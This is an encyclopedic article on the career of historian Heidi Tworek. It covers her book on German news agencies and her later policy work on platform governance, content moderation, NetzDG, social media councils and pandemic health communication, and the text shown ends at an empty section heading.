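# Heidi Tworek: career and work from media history to platform and AI governance

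## Training as a historian and the book News from Germany, to 2019

Heidi Tworek is a historian of media and communications at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver. She holds a Canada Research Chair, a federally funded research professorship, and directs UBC's Centre for the Study of Democratic Institutions. She is also a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. Her historical work is mostly about how news travelled in the first half of the twentieth century. Her policy work is about platform governance, the public and private rules under which online platforms operate and are held accountable. Much of this work concerns content moderation, a platform's decisions to remove, restrict, label or rank what users post. She has also written on generative AI, systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request.

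### Education and first posts

Tworek studied German and Latin at Cambridge and graduated in 2006 with a double first. She then went to Harvard, where she took a master's degree in 2008 and a doctorate in history in 2012, according to the University of British Columbia's history department. Harvard's repository lists the historians Charles Maier, David Blackbourn and Niall Ferguson with her thesis.

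Tworek's thesis, *Magic Connections* (Evans 2012, submitted under the name Heidi Jacqueline Evans), already contained the core of the later book. The title comes from a Nazi news editor who in 1934 spoke of indefinable "magic connections" between news and politics. Tworek set out to explain why so many powerful Germans believed in these connections. The research covered twelve archives and seven countries, according to Tworek's summary for the Business History Conference, a scholarly association. In 2014 the thesis won the Herman E. Krooss Prize for the best dissertation in business history.

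Before leaving Harvard, she worked there as a lecturer and assistant director of undergraduate studies in the history department, according to ExpertFile, a directory of academic experts. By 2017 she had also held visiting fellowships at the German Marshall Fund's Transatlantic Academy in Washington, Birkbeck in London and the Centre for Contemporary History in Potsdam, and she managed a website on the history of the United Nations. She moved to UBC in Vancouver as an assistant professor of international history in 2015 or slightly earlier. Her thesis summary, *Magic Connections* (Tworek 2015), went online in July 2015 and lists both Harvard and UBC as her affiliations. UBC's Faculty of Arts awarded her a travel grant that November.

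### The argument of *News from Germany*

Harvard University Press published Tworek's *News from Germany: The Competition to Control World Communications, 1900–1945* in 2019. The book is about news agencies, which gather news and sell it wholesale to newspapers and broadcasters. In an article for the *Business History Review*, Tworek (2015) called the agencies "news wholesalers" and the newspapers their "retail clients". Few papers could pay for their own correspondents. As late as 1926, by Tworek's figures, nine in ten German newspapers had none in Berlin or abroad. Anyone who could influence an agency could therefore reach hundreds of papers at once, mostly unnoticed, because papers often printed agency reports without naming the source. Most of the new city newspapers appearing across Germany around 1900 bought their raw news from the same agency, Wolff, even though the press looked more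 varied than ever.

Gathering news by telegraph meant paying for a network of correspondents and for every telegram they sent. Marginal Revolution's *The Competition to Control World Communications, 1900-1945* (2019), a short notice of the book on an economics blog, says so few firms could do this because of these fixed costs. The French agency Havas dates from the early 1830s, Wolff from 1849 and Britain's Reuters from 1851. From 1870 the three ran a cartel that lasted until the Second World War, with a break during the First. Each agency collected news in its own territory, added it to a common pool, and had the sole right to sell the pooled news in that territory. Reuters had the British Empire, Havas had the French colonies, Spain and South America, and Wolff had continental Europe and Germany's smaller colonial holdings. The American Associated Press joined in 1893.

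A news agency's rank in the cartel depended on its country's access to the submarine telegraph cables that carried foreign news across the oceans. In *Agencies of disruption* (2019), the critic Andrew Stuttaford notes that more than half of the world's cable was still in British hands in 1913. Reuters therefore ranked first and Wolff a distant third. In *Breaking News*, a September 2020 review, Sarah Nelson describes how German elites came to believe that their weak empire and weak news agency each kept the other weak. In *How Not to Build a World Wireless Network* (2016), Tworek showed that Germans also imagined the British using cables to blacken Germany's name, spy on it and "poison" neutral countries against it. Her broader point was that what people believe their rivals are doing with a technology can steer investment, whether or not the belief is accurate.

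Germany invested in wireless telegraphy, which needed no British cables and had no lines for an enemy to cut. The government and the military first built a wireless network to connect the colonies. After Britain cut Germany's submarine cables at the start of the First World War, they expanded the plan to a worldwide network. The German government owned and ran a news agency, Transocean, to supply it with news. *The Path to Freedom* (Evans 2010), an early article by Tworek, traces Transocean's transmissions past the British blockade to ships at sea and to East Asia, where German telegraph news had never had much influence. Some of this material reached foreign editors under bland labels such as "Overseas News Agency", so they did not always know they were printing German news. The Wolff agency played a comparable role inside Germany. *Wolff Telegraph Bureau* (Tworek 2015), an encyclopedia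 entry, explains that newspapers under wartime censorship tended to reprint Wolff's reports word for word.

Tworek uses the term "news agency consensus" for the conviction, shared by German elites across party lines, that whoever controlled the news agencies could advance the country's political, economic and cultural aims. The book follows that conviction from the Kaiser's empire through the Weimar Republic, the democracy of 1918 to 1933, and into the Nazi dictatorship. She studies what officials and industrialists assumed about readers, and what they spent and built because of those assumptions. She does not try to measure what readers thought, since opinion polling began only in the 1930s and the evidence for earlier decades is thin. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Power of the News Media in Germany and Beyond* (2019) quotes her conclusion that "what often mattered more was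 what elites thought that citizens wanted".

Her account of the end of the monarchy shows how much one agency report could matter. On 7 November 1918 the Social Democrats gave the chancellor, Prince Max von Baden, 24 hours to obtain the abdication of Kaiser Wilhelm II, but the Kaiser refused. The Social Democratic ministers left the government on the morning of 9 November. Max, who feared revolution and civil war, then announced that the Kaiser had abdicated, although he had not, and handed the chancellorship to the Social Democrats' leader, Friedrich Ebert. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, describes the transfer as unconstitutional. Wilhelm did not sign an abdication until 28 November, nineteen days after the announcement, when he was in exile in the Netherlands, according to dpa Picture-Alliance's *The end of the empire*.

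Tworek writes that the communiqué "set off a chain reaction of events" that ended the war and created the republic. In a 2021 review of *News from Germany* in *German History*, the historian Jochen Hung objects that an uprising by Wilhelm's own subjects brought him down, not a news report. Hung seems right about the causes, since the ultimatum and the resignations both came before the announcement. The episode does support the narrower claim that a chancellor in a crisis used a news report as an instrument of government, and that events then proceeded as if the report were true.

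After the war the consensus held, but Wolff lost its favoured position. It had been close to the wartime state and was partly blamed for the defeat. In March 1920 it gave in to the leaders of the Kapp Putsch, a failed right-wing coup, and lost the trust of the centre and the left as well. Politicians of all parties looked for other suppliers of news. The most successful was Telegraph Union, owned by the industrialist Alfred Hugenberg. His group also owned paper, printing and advertising businesses, so he could run the agency at a loss. Wolff had to satisfy both the government and its paying customers, who wanted accurate news, while Telegraph Union only had to serve a nationalist line. Tworek traces one of Telegraph Union's false reports through the German press to show the consequences. Nelson, who knows the long scholarly debate over whether owners' politics shape the news, found this chapter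 "utterly convincing".

Tworek's article in the *Business History Review* compared two German multinationals and found that political news had most effect when it was free and widely available, while economic news had most effect when it was expensive and exclusive. The Weimar government tried the second approach in 1920 with Eildienst, a wireless service for business subscribers that was meant to steady confidence at home and regain influence abroad. Eildienst made money, but in Hung's judgement it did not really achieve either of the government's aims.

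According to the publisher's summary in the University of British Columbia's *Professor Heidi Tworek’s book “News from Germany” is now available*, Germany tried to control world communications for nearly fifty years and almost succeeded. Its results varied by region. German news broadcasts never arrived reliably in 1920s Istanbul, so the Foreign Ministry secretly paid the salary of a press officer, von Ritgen, who placed German stories in Turkish newspapers. Germany did better in Latin America. By the end of the Second World War, Transocean was broadcasting from the large transmitter at Nauen, near Berlin, to stations from Mexico to Brazil, with more hours a day in Spanish than in any other foreign language. The alliance with Japan opened East Asia briefly, and on Japan's terms. These examples show where Germany could supply news, but Tworek thinks German officials badly overrated how much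 it changed minds abroad.

The last part of the book's argument covers the Nazi takeover of the news in 1933. Weimar officials had tried to protect the republic by tightening the state's hold on news. They supervised radio to keep party politics off the air, and in the early 1930s they turned Wolff into a government agency. The Nazis merged Wolff and Telegraph Union into a single state agency, the German News Bureau, dismissed its Jewish employees and promoted sympathisers. They kept the existing contracts with the big foreign agencies. They also kept the Hellschreiber, a teleprinter that could send text to many receivers at once, which Weimar officials had backed as an answer to British cables. Tworek concludes that the controls meant to protect the republic made it quick and easy for the Nazis to capture the news.

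Hung agrees that control of the news agencies and radio helped the new regime, but argues that the emphasis on inherited policy hides how the Nazis subdued privately owned newspapers through extortion, bans, beatings and the compliance of many journalists. The two accounts are compatible if each is limited to the media it explains best. Inherited policy explains a good deal about Wolff, which was already a government agency by January 1933, and about radio, which the state already supervised. It explains much less about Hugenberg's privately owned Telegraph Union or the thousands of private papers, which limits the lessons for regulation that readers can draw from the book.

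### Prizes and reviews

The book won the Business History Conference's Ralph Gomory Prize and the Wiener Holocaust Library's Ernst Fraenkel Prize in 2020. A year later it became the first winner of the David Barclay Book Prize, whose jury, in the German Studies Association's *Winter Newsletter* (2021), praised an "extraordinary array" of archival sources. Reviewers also praised the research. Nelson counted at least nineteen archives, seven more than the thesis had drawn on. In an Italian review also titled *News from Germany* (2021), Gabriele Balbi pointed out that the standard histories of cables and wireless concentrate on Britain and the United States, and that Tworek had filled the German gap. Hung thought the book's main contribution was to show that the same assumptions about news, and often the same staff, carried on across 1918 and 1933, the dates at which political histories of Germany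 break.

Nelson's criticism goes deeper than Hung's. Since the 1970s, scholars of communication have studied how Western agencies dominated news in Africa, Asia and Latin America, and Nelson thinks that Tworek used their facts but not their theories. The book treats empire mainly as a contest among Germany, Britain and France. Germany seemed short of colonies and cables from Berlin, but its network looked large from German South West Africa or Samoa. Nelson also doubts that German news had as little effect as Tworek maintains, because journalists in Latin America, Africa and Asia were complaining from the 1910s and 1920s that the cartel kept their own agencies from growing. These complaints were about who could afford to supply news, so they do not quite contradict Tworek's doubt that German news persuaded its readers. But they do suggest that she judged success largely by what German officials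 had hoped for, and that research in archives in Tanzania or Samoa might lead to a different conclusion.

Several readers related the book's account of the 1920s to the internet, but they drew different conclusions. The Barclay jury saw implications for research on digital monopolies over news. Stuttaford took the fate of Weimar's controls as a warning against the laws on online speech that European governments were then passing. Tworek's own closing lessons, as the Foreign Policy Research Institute summarises them, are more guarded: democratic institutions do not guarantee free news media; news earns so little that it is always open to outside influence; communications technology is neither good nor bad in itself; and the influence of news is very hard to measure.

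### Health information and the edited volumes

In June 2019 the *American Historical Review* published Tworek's "Communicable Disease: Information, Health, and Globalization in the Interwar Period". She had given a talk with the same main title in March 2016, on how the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, used information to prevent epidemics. The article extended her interest in information networks to public health less than a year before Covid-19, and led to the later research on health communication for which she holds the Canada Research Chair.

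Tworek has also co-edited three volumes of history. *Exorbitant Expectations* (2018), edited with Jonas Brendebach and Martin Herzer, is about international organisations and the media in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The *Routledge Companion to the Makers of Global Business* (2019), edited with Teresa da Silva Lopes and Christina Lubinski, has 37 chapters on business history. *The Interwar World* (2023), edited with Andrew Denning, has 40 chapters on the years between the two world wars.

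## From history to policy advice, 2017 to 2021

While Tworek was writing *News from Germany*, far-right groups revived Nazi terms such as *Lügenpresse* ("lying press") to attack journalists. "The present caught up with history", she later told legislators. In March 2019 the podcast EU Scream presented the book, in *Disinformation in Perspective*, as a source of lessons for the age of Google, Facebook and Twitter. By then Tworek was already involved in policy work. After the German Marshall Fund's Transatlantic Academy, she became a non-resident fellow of the Fund and worked with its Alliance for Securing Democracy. She held a similar fellowship at the Canadian Global Affairs Institute, a foreign-policy think tank.

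### *Poisoning Democracy*

In November 2018 the Public Policy Forum, a Canadian think tank, published *Poisoning Democracy*, a report on abuse and hate on social media (Tenove, Tworek and McKelvey 2018). The report used the term "harmful speech" for communication that threatens, abuses or denigrates people, or incites violence, and so may keep them out of politics. Some of this speech was already illegal in Canada, but much of it was not, including coordinated harassment in which no single message breaks the law. Criminal cases were also slow and costly, so in practice foreign companies decided most of what Canadians saw, with little public oversight.

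The report drew on a two-day workshop of international experts in Ottawa, interviews and published research. Tenove and colleagues acknowledged that their Canadian evidence was limited. A 2016 survey had found that over a quarter of Canadians had experienced harassment on social media, but surveys defined harassment differently and platforms often did not break down their figures by country. These gaps shaped the recommendations, which mostly aimed to gather more information and build institutions. The report called for a government task force to enforce existing law better, clear expectations about what companies must disclose, and funding for research and civil society groups. It also proposed a Moderation Standards Council, an early form of the social media councils that Tworek later promoted abroad.

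### Germany's law on illegal posts

Tworek also helped steer the Transatlantic Working Group, which looked for ways to reduce hate speech, extremism and deception online without harming free expression. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania convened this group of 28 politicians, company officials, campaigners and academics in 2019. For its first meeting, she and Paddy Leerssen, a doctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam, examined Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which took full effect in January 2018.

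In *An Analysis of Germany's NetzDG Law*, Tworek and Leerssen (2019) stressed that the law created no new speech offences. It required platforms with more than two million users in Germany to enforce 22 existing criminal provisions, including those on insult and incitement to hatred. Once a user reported a post, the platform had 24 hours to remove it if it was "manifestly unlawful" and seven days if it was less obviously illegal. Fines could reach €50 million. Platforms receiving more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish reports on their moderation every six months.

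Critics predicted that short deadlines and large fines would push companies to delete lawful posts, and objected that companies would be doing the work of courts. The first reports were mixed. In the first half of 2018, YouTube handled 214,827 reported items and removed or blocked 27 per cent, while Twitter received 264,818 complaints and removed just under 11 per cent. Facebook received only 1,704. Tworek and Leerssen attributed this gap to where the companies placed their complaint forms. YouTube and Twitter put a link beside every post, while Facebook put its form on a separate page several clicks away.

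They also noticed that platforms checked a reported post against their own community guidelines first, and considered German law only if the post passed. Google's figures showed that it made most removals under its own rules. They concluded that NetzDG was in practice mostly a "community guidelines enforcement law".

*Germany's NetzDG*, another study of the law, found neither a flood of takedown requests nor the reflexive deletion that critics had feared. The removal rates fit that finding, since a company deleting on reflex would have removed far more than a quarter of what users reported. But the rates cannot show whether the deleted posts were illegal. Tworek and Leerssen therefore proposed a repository of deleted posts for researchers, prompt notice to people whose posts drew complaints, and a proper appeals process. A 2021 case study, *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate*, went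 further, arguing that deletion rules are a poor fit for social media because platforms influence users' behaviour in many ways besides removing posts.

Tworek and Leerssen did credit the law with getting the companies' attention. Germany had tried a voluntary arrangement since 2015, and a government study in early 2017 found that YouTube deleted 90 per cent of criminal content within the requested 24 hours, Facebook 39 per cent and Twitter 1 per cent.

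### The Ottawa testimony and its five lessons

On 27 May 2019 Tworek testified in Ottawa before the International Grand Committee on Big Data, Privacy and Democracy. Legislators had formed the group the year before, after Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, declined to appear before a British parliamentary committee. The official transcript, the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *ETHI Committee Meeting* (2019), lists twelve countries, including Canada, Britain, Singapore and St. Lucia. The other witnesses included Shoshana Zuboff, whose book on "surveillance capitalism" had just appeared, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Members asked no questions that evening.

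Her written statement, *International Grand Committee on Big Data, Privacy, and Democracy* (Tworek 2019), offered five lessons from history. Tworek (2020) expanded them into a chapter of *The Disinformation Age* and included much more of the evidence.

She first argued that disinformation is a problem of international relations. States turn to information warfare, she wrote, when they feel encircled or weak, or want to become greater powers. In the 1860s and 1870s, Bismarck did not mind that British and French firms supplied most of the news from outside Europe. German elites began to object in the 1890s, when they wanted an empire, although the news service had not got worse. Tworek saw present-day Russia in a similar position and concluded that governments need diplomacy as well as media rules to counter disinformation.

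The second lesson was about physical infrastructure. Britain's cutting of German cables in 1914 had pushed Germany towards radio, and German submarines cut British cables in return for much of the war. Tworek told the committee that undersea fibre-optic cables carry 95 to 99 per cent of international data and that Google partly owned 8.5 per cent of submarine cables. China was investing in 5G networks and international news services at the same time, as Germany had once built transmitters and a news agency together. She wanted legislators to monitor who owns the networks as well as the content they carry.

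Her third lesson was that business structures often matter more than individual pieces of content. She could draw on the history of the news agencies and of Alfred Hugenberg, whose loss-making Telegraph Union had supplied nationalist news to provincial papers. In UBC Okanagan's *Interview with Heidi Tworek*, she explained that owners did not need to dictate each article, because they could push journalists towards certain kinds of content. She argued that the modern bottleneck is a handful of platforms whose workings few people understand. Only 29 per cent of Americans and Britons knew that an algorithm arranged their Facebook feed. She said companies should, at a minimum, disclose how their algorithms work. On the podcast Policy Prompt, she acknowledged that the analogy is limited, because the agencies supplied nearly every newspaper, whereas people today can also turn to television, radio,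 podcasts and the press.

The fifth lesson was that better communication cannot make up for economic and social discontent. Her chapter cites a small German town in the 1920s whose only newspaper, a right-wing one, told readers how to vote in a referendum, and most of the town voted the other way. Another study found that Hitler's speeches had almost no effect on most election results. Tworek concluded that governments must deal with problems such as inequality directly. This evidence is also a reason not to expect too much from platform regulation, including her own proposals.

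### Hans Bredow and German radio

Tworek supports the fourth lesson, that democracies need robust regulatory institutions, with the story of Hans Bredow. She told it most fully in *A Lesson From 1930s Germany*, an essay published in *The Atlantic* that same week (Tworek 2019). Bredow was the official who regulated radio in the Weimar Republic when the technology emerged in the early 1920s. He hoped education and entertainment would unite Germans after the defeat of 1918, and he wanted to keep politics off the air because he feared it would inflame an already tense country.

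At first Bredow let private companies broadcast. From the mid-1920s stations began to carry some news, and officials worried that it could provoke uprisings or turn listeners against democracy. As the republic grew less stable, Bredow and others pushed through reforms in 1926 and 1932 that put radio content under direct state supervision. He believed this would help save the republic. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the state already controlled the infrastructure and the programmes, so Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, could take over radio at once. The Nazis imprisoned Bredow for standing up for democratic values. After the war he helped rebuild broadcasting in West Germany.

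Tworek used the case to argue that radio helped the Nazis to keep power rather than to win it. Goebbels said in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken and used power without the radio and the aeroplane, and people often read this as proof that radio brought Hitler to power. In Tworek's reading, the aeroplane helped the Nazis to win power, because Hitler flew to several rallies a day in 1932.

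The example is good evidence that powers over content pass to whoever governs next. In her chapter, Tworek turned this into a practical test, saying that people who would accept a law on removing hate speech under President Emmanuel Macron should ask whether they would accept it under a President Marine Le Pen.

The story is weaker evidence about what would have happened without the reforms. The Nazis subdued privately owned newspapers by force, as Jochen Hung pointed out in his review of her book, and private broadcasters would probably have fared no better. State supervision may have saved the regime some time without deciding the outcome. The story also does not show whether keeping party politics off the air did any good before 1933.

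How far the warning applies today depends on the law. Weimar officials supervised programmes directly. Singapore's 2019 law on online falsehoods, which Tworek criticised in the essay, comes close to that because it lets the government order platforms to remove statements that the authorities consider false. A duty to publish data on moderation would give a future government much less control over content. NetzDG falls between the two, since companies decide what to remove but the state sets the list of offences and the fines.

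Tworek still thought governments should act on platforms, writing in the essay that "action is needed". She told the committee that legislators should "democracy-proof" their solutions by giving civil society a permanent place in any new institution, protecting privacy and avoiding rules that entrench the biggest companies' dominance.

### Social media councils

In Ottawa, Tworek recommended a social media council, a forum where companies, civil society groups and others would meet regularly to discuss content moderation and related problems. The free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 had also proposed such councils, and David Kaye, the United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of expression, had endorsed them in 2018.

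*Poisoning Democracy* proposed a fairly strong Canadian version of the council, modelled on the Canadian Broadcast Standards Council, through which broadcasters enforce their own codes of conduct. Tenove and colleagues recommended that the CRTC, the country's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, require large platforms to join. Human rights organisations, Indigenous communities and political parties would also take part. The council would write a code of conduct, hear appeals against moderation decisions, arrange data access for researchers and have enforcement tools such as fines. The report also listed weaker options, the weakest being a purely advisory body.

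Tworek's essay in CIGI's *Models for Platform Governance* (2019) presented the idea to an international audience. She compared councils with two other bodies. Facebook was setting up a 40-member oversight board to review its moderation decisions, but the board would serve one company and face cases from all over the world. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism linked several companies through a shared database of terrorist images and videos, but it had no public oversight and gave outside researchers no access. Councils would cover the industry and include civil society from the start, especially the groups most affected by moderation decisions. They could hear from people who had suffered harassment or failed to overturn a removal, and discuss moderators' working conditions.

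Tworek left open whether a council should be national, regional or global, and whether it should judge individual cases or only set general principles. She laid out four degrees of state involvement, from codes that an industry writes and enforces itself to rules that a government makes and enforces, but did not choose among them. She did propose international human rights law as a common baseline, so that councils in different countries could work together.

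The main objection is that such bodies would lack power. Taylor Owen, a McGill University professor who later edited the CIGI essays, made the general case at the same Ottawa hearing. He said that self-regulation and even many forms of co-regulation had proved insufficient because the companies' financial incentives were "powerfully aligned against meaningful reform" (transcript on openparliament.ca). ARTICLE 19's model is especially open to this objection. Pierre François Docquir's essay in the CIGI collection describes it as voluntary and free of legal obligations, so that its strength depends on the platforms' good faith.

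Tworek and her Canadian co-authors replied in Policy Options, an online magazine, that companies would not necessarily fight regulation. Zuckerberg had written in November 2018 that everyone would benefit from clearer expectations from governments. *Poisoning Democracy* gave a stronger answer, calling for fines and the threat of more intrusive regulation to get companies to participate. Germany's experience supports this answer. But forcing companies to join a council under threat of fines moves closer to the state control over speech that Tworek warned about in the Bredow case. The proposal therefore depends on keeping the government's power to compel participation separate from decisions about particular posts, and the 2019 essay did not settle how to do that.

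Councils also raise doubts about legitimacy, since nobody elects them to rule on citizens' speech. The Transatlantic Working Group's *Freedom and Accountability* (2020), whose drafting Tworek led with the writer Peter Pomerantsev, offered a partial answer. Councils would recommend policies, set basic standards or review selected cases. Disputes about whether a post was legal would go to "e-courts", fast online courts with specially trained magistrates. A public regulator would make platforms disclose how they moderate and could punish repeated failures. The group held that Facebook's board could not replace an independent council because Facebook had chosen its members. It did not choose between the single global council that Stanford researchers wanted and the national or regional councils that ARTICLE 19 wanted.

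Interest in social media councils continued, particularly in Germany. *Platform-Proofing Democracy* (Kettemann and Fertmann 2021) treated them as a way to make platforms more accountable to the public. Matthias Kettemann then co-edited the 2023 report *Platform://Democracy*, whose subtitle still refers to the "potential" of social media councils. Five years after *Poisoning Democracy*, councils had supporters but were still largely a proposal.

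### Donald Trump's removal from platforms

In January 2021, Twitter, Facebook, Shopify and other companies removed Donald Trump from their platforms after the attack on the US Capitol. Tworek discussed the decisions that month on Law Bytes, a podcast hosted by the Canadian law professor Michael Geist. Geist (2021) introduced her as one of Canada's most prolific thinkers on platform policy. The notes for the episode, *Heidi Tworek on the Challenges of Internet Platform Regulation* (2021), link to her article "The Dangerous Inconsistencies of Digital Platform Policies".

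Tworek argued that debates about platform governance concentrate too much on the United States. UBC's school of public policy (SPPGA) summarises her as saying that platform companies' different responses to events in the United States and to the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar showed that they did not apply consistent principles. She had written in her CIGI essay that hate-filled Facebook posts accelerated the violent expulsion of the Rohingya.

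Her earlier work suggests a reason why the companies acted differently, though one contrast cannot confirm it. Tworek and Leerssen had observed that countries outside the United States seemed to get sustained attention from social media companies only if they were huge markets, threatened large fines, or had serious human rights violations that journalists exposed. *Poisoning Democracy* had noted that Canada could not become a bigger market and would therefore need real penalties and allies abroad to get the companies' attention.

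## Research chair, centre director and CIGI fellow, 2019 to 2026

CIGI appointed Tworek a senior fellow and monthly columnist in December 2020, according to her curriculum vitae (Tworek, 2025), shortly before she wrote about Trump's removal from social media. UBC had promoted her to associate professor in July 2020 and added public policy to her title. She became a full professor in July 2024.

### The research chair and the centre

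Tworek received a Tier II Canada Research Chair in 2021. Tier II chairs are for researchers regarded as emerging leaders, and hers brought CAD 600,000. Her chair is in the history and policy of health communications, which connects to her earlier work on how the League of Nations spread information about epidemics. It covers platforms mainly because doctors and health officials now use them to reach the public.

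Tier II chairs run for five years and can be renewed once, so a first term that began in 2021 would end in 2026. Her UBC School of Public Policy and Global Affairs profile, *Heidi Tworek*, lists an article from September 2026 and still gives her the title. The chair may have been renewed, or she may have been in the last months of a first term.

On 1 July 2022 Tworek succeeded the political scientist Gerald Baier as director of the Centre for the Study of Democratic Institutions (CSDI), part of the same UBC school. According to the school's announcement, *Dr. Heidi Tworek Appointed Director of the Centre for the Study of Democratic Institutions*, the centre supports research and teaching on citizen participation, constitutional government and countries in political transition. It also trains people who want to go into politics. In 2021 its Institute for Future Legislators met online, where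 participants from across Canada took part in a long simulation guided by practitioners from all parties.

Tworek said on her appointment that she wanted to tackle "issues from health to online abuse", and later publications from the Centre for the Study of Democratic Institutions have mostly kept to that plan. They include a 2023 report on communication about mpox, written with Joseph Flores, and a policy brief on the harassment of university researchers. *Municipal Matters* (2025) extended the centre's work to climate policy. The centre describes it as a study of how to discuss local climate action when false information is spreading. The centre has also worked on generative AI and elections. Its *People* page lists Chris Tenove, Tworek's co-author on *Poisoning Democracy*, as assistant director.

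### Communication during Covid-19

Tworek began writing about pandemic communication within weeks of the first lockdowns. In April 2020 she published an article for the German Marshall Fund on communication as a "medical intervention", and another for the Brookings Institution on why the United States needed a pandemic communications unit. That September, Tworek, Ian Beacock and Eseohe Ojo published the main study, *Democratic Health Communications during Covid-19*, a 112-page comparison of how democracies spoke to their citizens about the virus.

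The report offered governments a framework for communicating in an emergency in ways that strengthen democratic norms and processes instead of weakening them, a higher standard than whether people followed the rules. The reasoning appears in the summary of a companion article on Germany, on the German Marshall Fund's *Heidi Tworek* page: "democratic health matters for public health", and vice versa. A government that explains itself and keeps its citizens' trust should find it easier to get them to act, while mishandling an emergency damages democracy as well as health.

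This is plausible, but a comparison of countries in September 2020 could test it only partly. Vaccines were still to come, as were the worst winter waves in many places. Countries that communicated well also differed from the others in their borders, their testing and their earlier experience of epidemics, so it is hard to say how much the communication itself achieved. The report is more convincing as a guide to practice. Tworek did not think officials had taken much of the advice, and in December 2021 she titled a CIGI column "In Pandemic Communications, the Learning Curve Is Strangely Absent".

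She also co-wrote the research agenda that came out of the World Health Organization's first conference on "infodemics", the floods of true and false information that accompany an outbreak. She and Ewout Frankema edited a November 2020 special issue of the *Journal of Global History*, with eleven articles on earlier pandemics and what they changed.

### Online abuse of candidates and health communicators

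Tworek and Tenove had meanwhile been studying hostility towards politicians. *Trolled on the Campaign Trail* (2020) analysed more than one million tweets directed at candidates in Canada's 2019 federal election, and drew on interviews with candidates, campaign staff and elected officials. Tweets can show how much hostility was aimed at candidates on one platform, but finding out how it affected them, or whether it changed how they campaigned, requires asking the people involved.

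*Damage Control*, a 2023 article in the journal *Political Communication* with Grace Lore, Trevor Deley and Jordan Buffie, examined how candidates interpret online incivility and respond to it. *Poisoning Democracy* had dealt with harmful speech, a narrower category. The distinction matters for policy because politicians have to put up with rude criticism, and a rule that treated every uncivil message as abuse would shield them from criticism by their own voters.

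During the pandemic, doctors, scientists and officials who explained Covid-19 in public faced similar treatment. British Columbia's human rights commissioner, who was holding an inquiry into hate in the pandemic, commissioned Tenove and Tworek to write an overview of online hate and a case study of the harassment of health communicators. They delivered both in June 2022. A larger funded project then aimed to build a network of health communicators to investigate the abuse and develop responses to it. In 2023 the centre published a short report on what the communicators had said.

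In the most recent study, published in *JMIR Infodemiology* in 2025, Lisa Wight, Tenove, Saima Hirani and Tworek combined numerical data with people's own accounts to examine the mental health and coping strategies of health communicators who had faced online abuse. Because the study is about people who had already been abused, it is not designed to show how common such abuse is in the profession, or how many people stopped speaking publicly because they feared it.

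Research on abuse also made Tworek wary of some popular remedies. In May 2021 she, Suzie Dunn and Will Perrin wrote a CIGI article on what Canada could learn from Britain's online safety bill. According to the CIGI page of UBC's School of Public Policy and Global Affairs, she thinks the figures that companies must report should not give them an incentive to silence the communities the law is supposed to help. For example, a company judged by how many posts it removes can improve its numbers by deleting angry replies from people who are being harassed.

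### The four domains of platform governance

In her largest collaborative project, Tworek has tried to widen the debate beyond such questions of content. In June and July 2022 CIGI published *The Four Domains of Global Platform Governance*, a series of 16 essays she edited with the Kenyan writer Nanjala Nyabola and Taylor Owen. The editors divided the field into content, data, competition and infrastructure. A year later Tworek and Owen applied the same framework to Canada in a second series. Contributors discussed their drafts at a workshop in Vancouver in February 2023, and the Canadian government helped pay for the project through its Digital Citizen Initiative, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Platform Governance Essay Series* page.

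The 16 short essays in *Platform Governance in Canada* (2023), by Andrey, Bednar and colleagues, show what each of the four domains covers. Content includes hate speech, disinformation, extremism and the rules for paid influencers during elections. Data includes privacy and the artificial intelligence law that Canada was then considering. Competition concerns the market power of a few global companies. Infrastructure, the broadest domain, includes cables, computing, energy and labour. It also includes Robert Hunt and Fenwick McKelvey's essay on ChatGPT, because generative AI depends on online material that other people produced and on the laws that govern its use.

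In their introduction, *About the Series*, Tworek and Owen argued that research and policy are both too often "siloed by topic" and have little contact with each other. Their example was Canada, where the government was working on bills about streaming services and payments to news organisations, a possible online safety law, an AI law and changes to competition law, without an overall framework. Research was also uneven. Six of the 16 essays dealt with content, which attracts the most public attention, while Tworek and Owen could find only two peer-reviewed articles on Shopify, Canada's large e-commerce platform, one by researchers in Germany and the other by researchers in Pakistan.

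They proposed advancing policy in all four domains together instead of looking for a single law that would fix platforms. Sam Andrey's essay on private messaging shows why this is both useful and difficult. In a 2020 survey, 26 per cent of Canadians said they received hate speech in private messages at least monthly. A law that covers only public posts gives companies a reason to build more closed services, but one that makes them scan private messages may break the encryption that protects everyone's privacy. In another survey, 87 per cent of Canadians wanted platforms to be required to remove illegal content from public pages, but only 40 per cent wanted this for private messages. Andrey therefore recommended that large messaging services assess their risks, let users report abuse and publish transparency reports, with no duty to scan messages.

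Here the four domains help to reveal a conflict between content rules and data protection that lawmakers might miss if they wrote separate bills. The framework does not resolve the conflict because it does not rank the domains, and Andrey had to weigh the two aims himself. The framework works best as a checklist for lawmakers, and CIGI has used it in roughly that way. *Rethinking Canada's Competition Policy in a Digital Economy*, CIGI's report on a January 2023 workshop, names the 2022 work by Nyabola, Owen and Tworek as one of its starting points.

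The editors also criticise the narrow geographic focus of the debate over platform rules. In her 2021 CIGI columns, Tworek asked whose democracy counts when companies set global rules and criticised what she called "Facebook's America-Centrism". European lawmakers have since become the main alternative source of rules, but a debate limited to the United States and the European Union still leaves out most of the world's users. *Global Platform Governance: Regulating Big Tech beyond the Transatlantic*, which Nyabola, Owen and Tworek edited for Bloomsbury, addresses this problem in 15 chapters. The UBC School of Public Policy and Global Affairs lists the book among Tworek's 2026 publications, without a release date.

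In *Why Global Platform Governance Is a Sham*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner predicts that governments will at most negotiate a few token agreements, which nobody will enforce and few will honour, while real regulation stays national. He was not replying to Tworek, and her view may be closer to his than it appears. In December 2021 she published an article headed "History Explains Why Global Content Moderation Cannot Work", and six months later she, Nyabola and Owen called for a "global response" to platforms. The two positions are compatible if a global response means that more countries take part in the debate and learn from each other's laws. Drezner's prediction would be a serious problem for a plan to write one worldwide rulebook, but much less of a problem for a project whose second stage was a set of recommendations for Canada alone.

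### Canada's digital dependence

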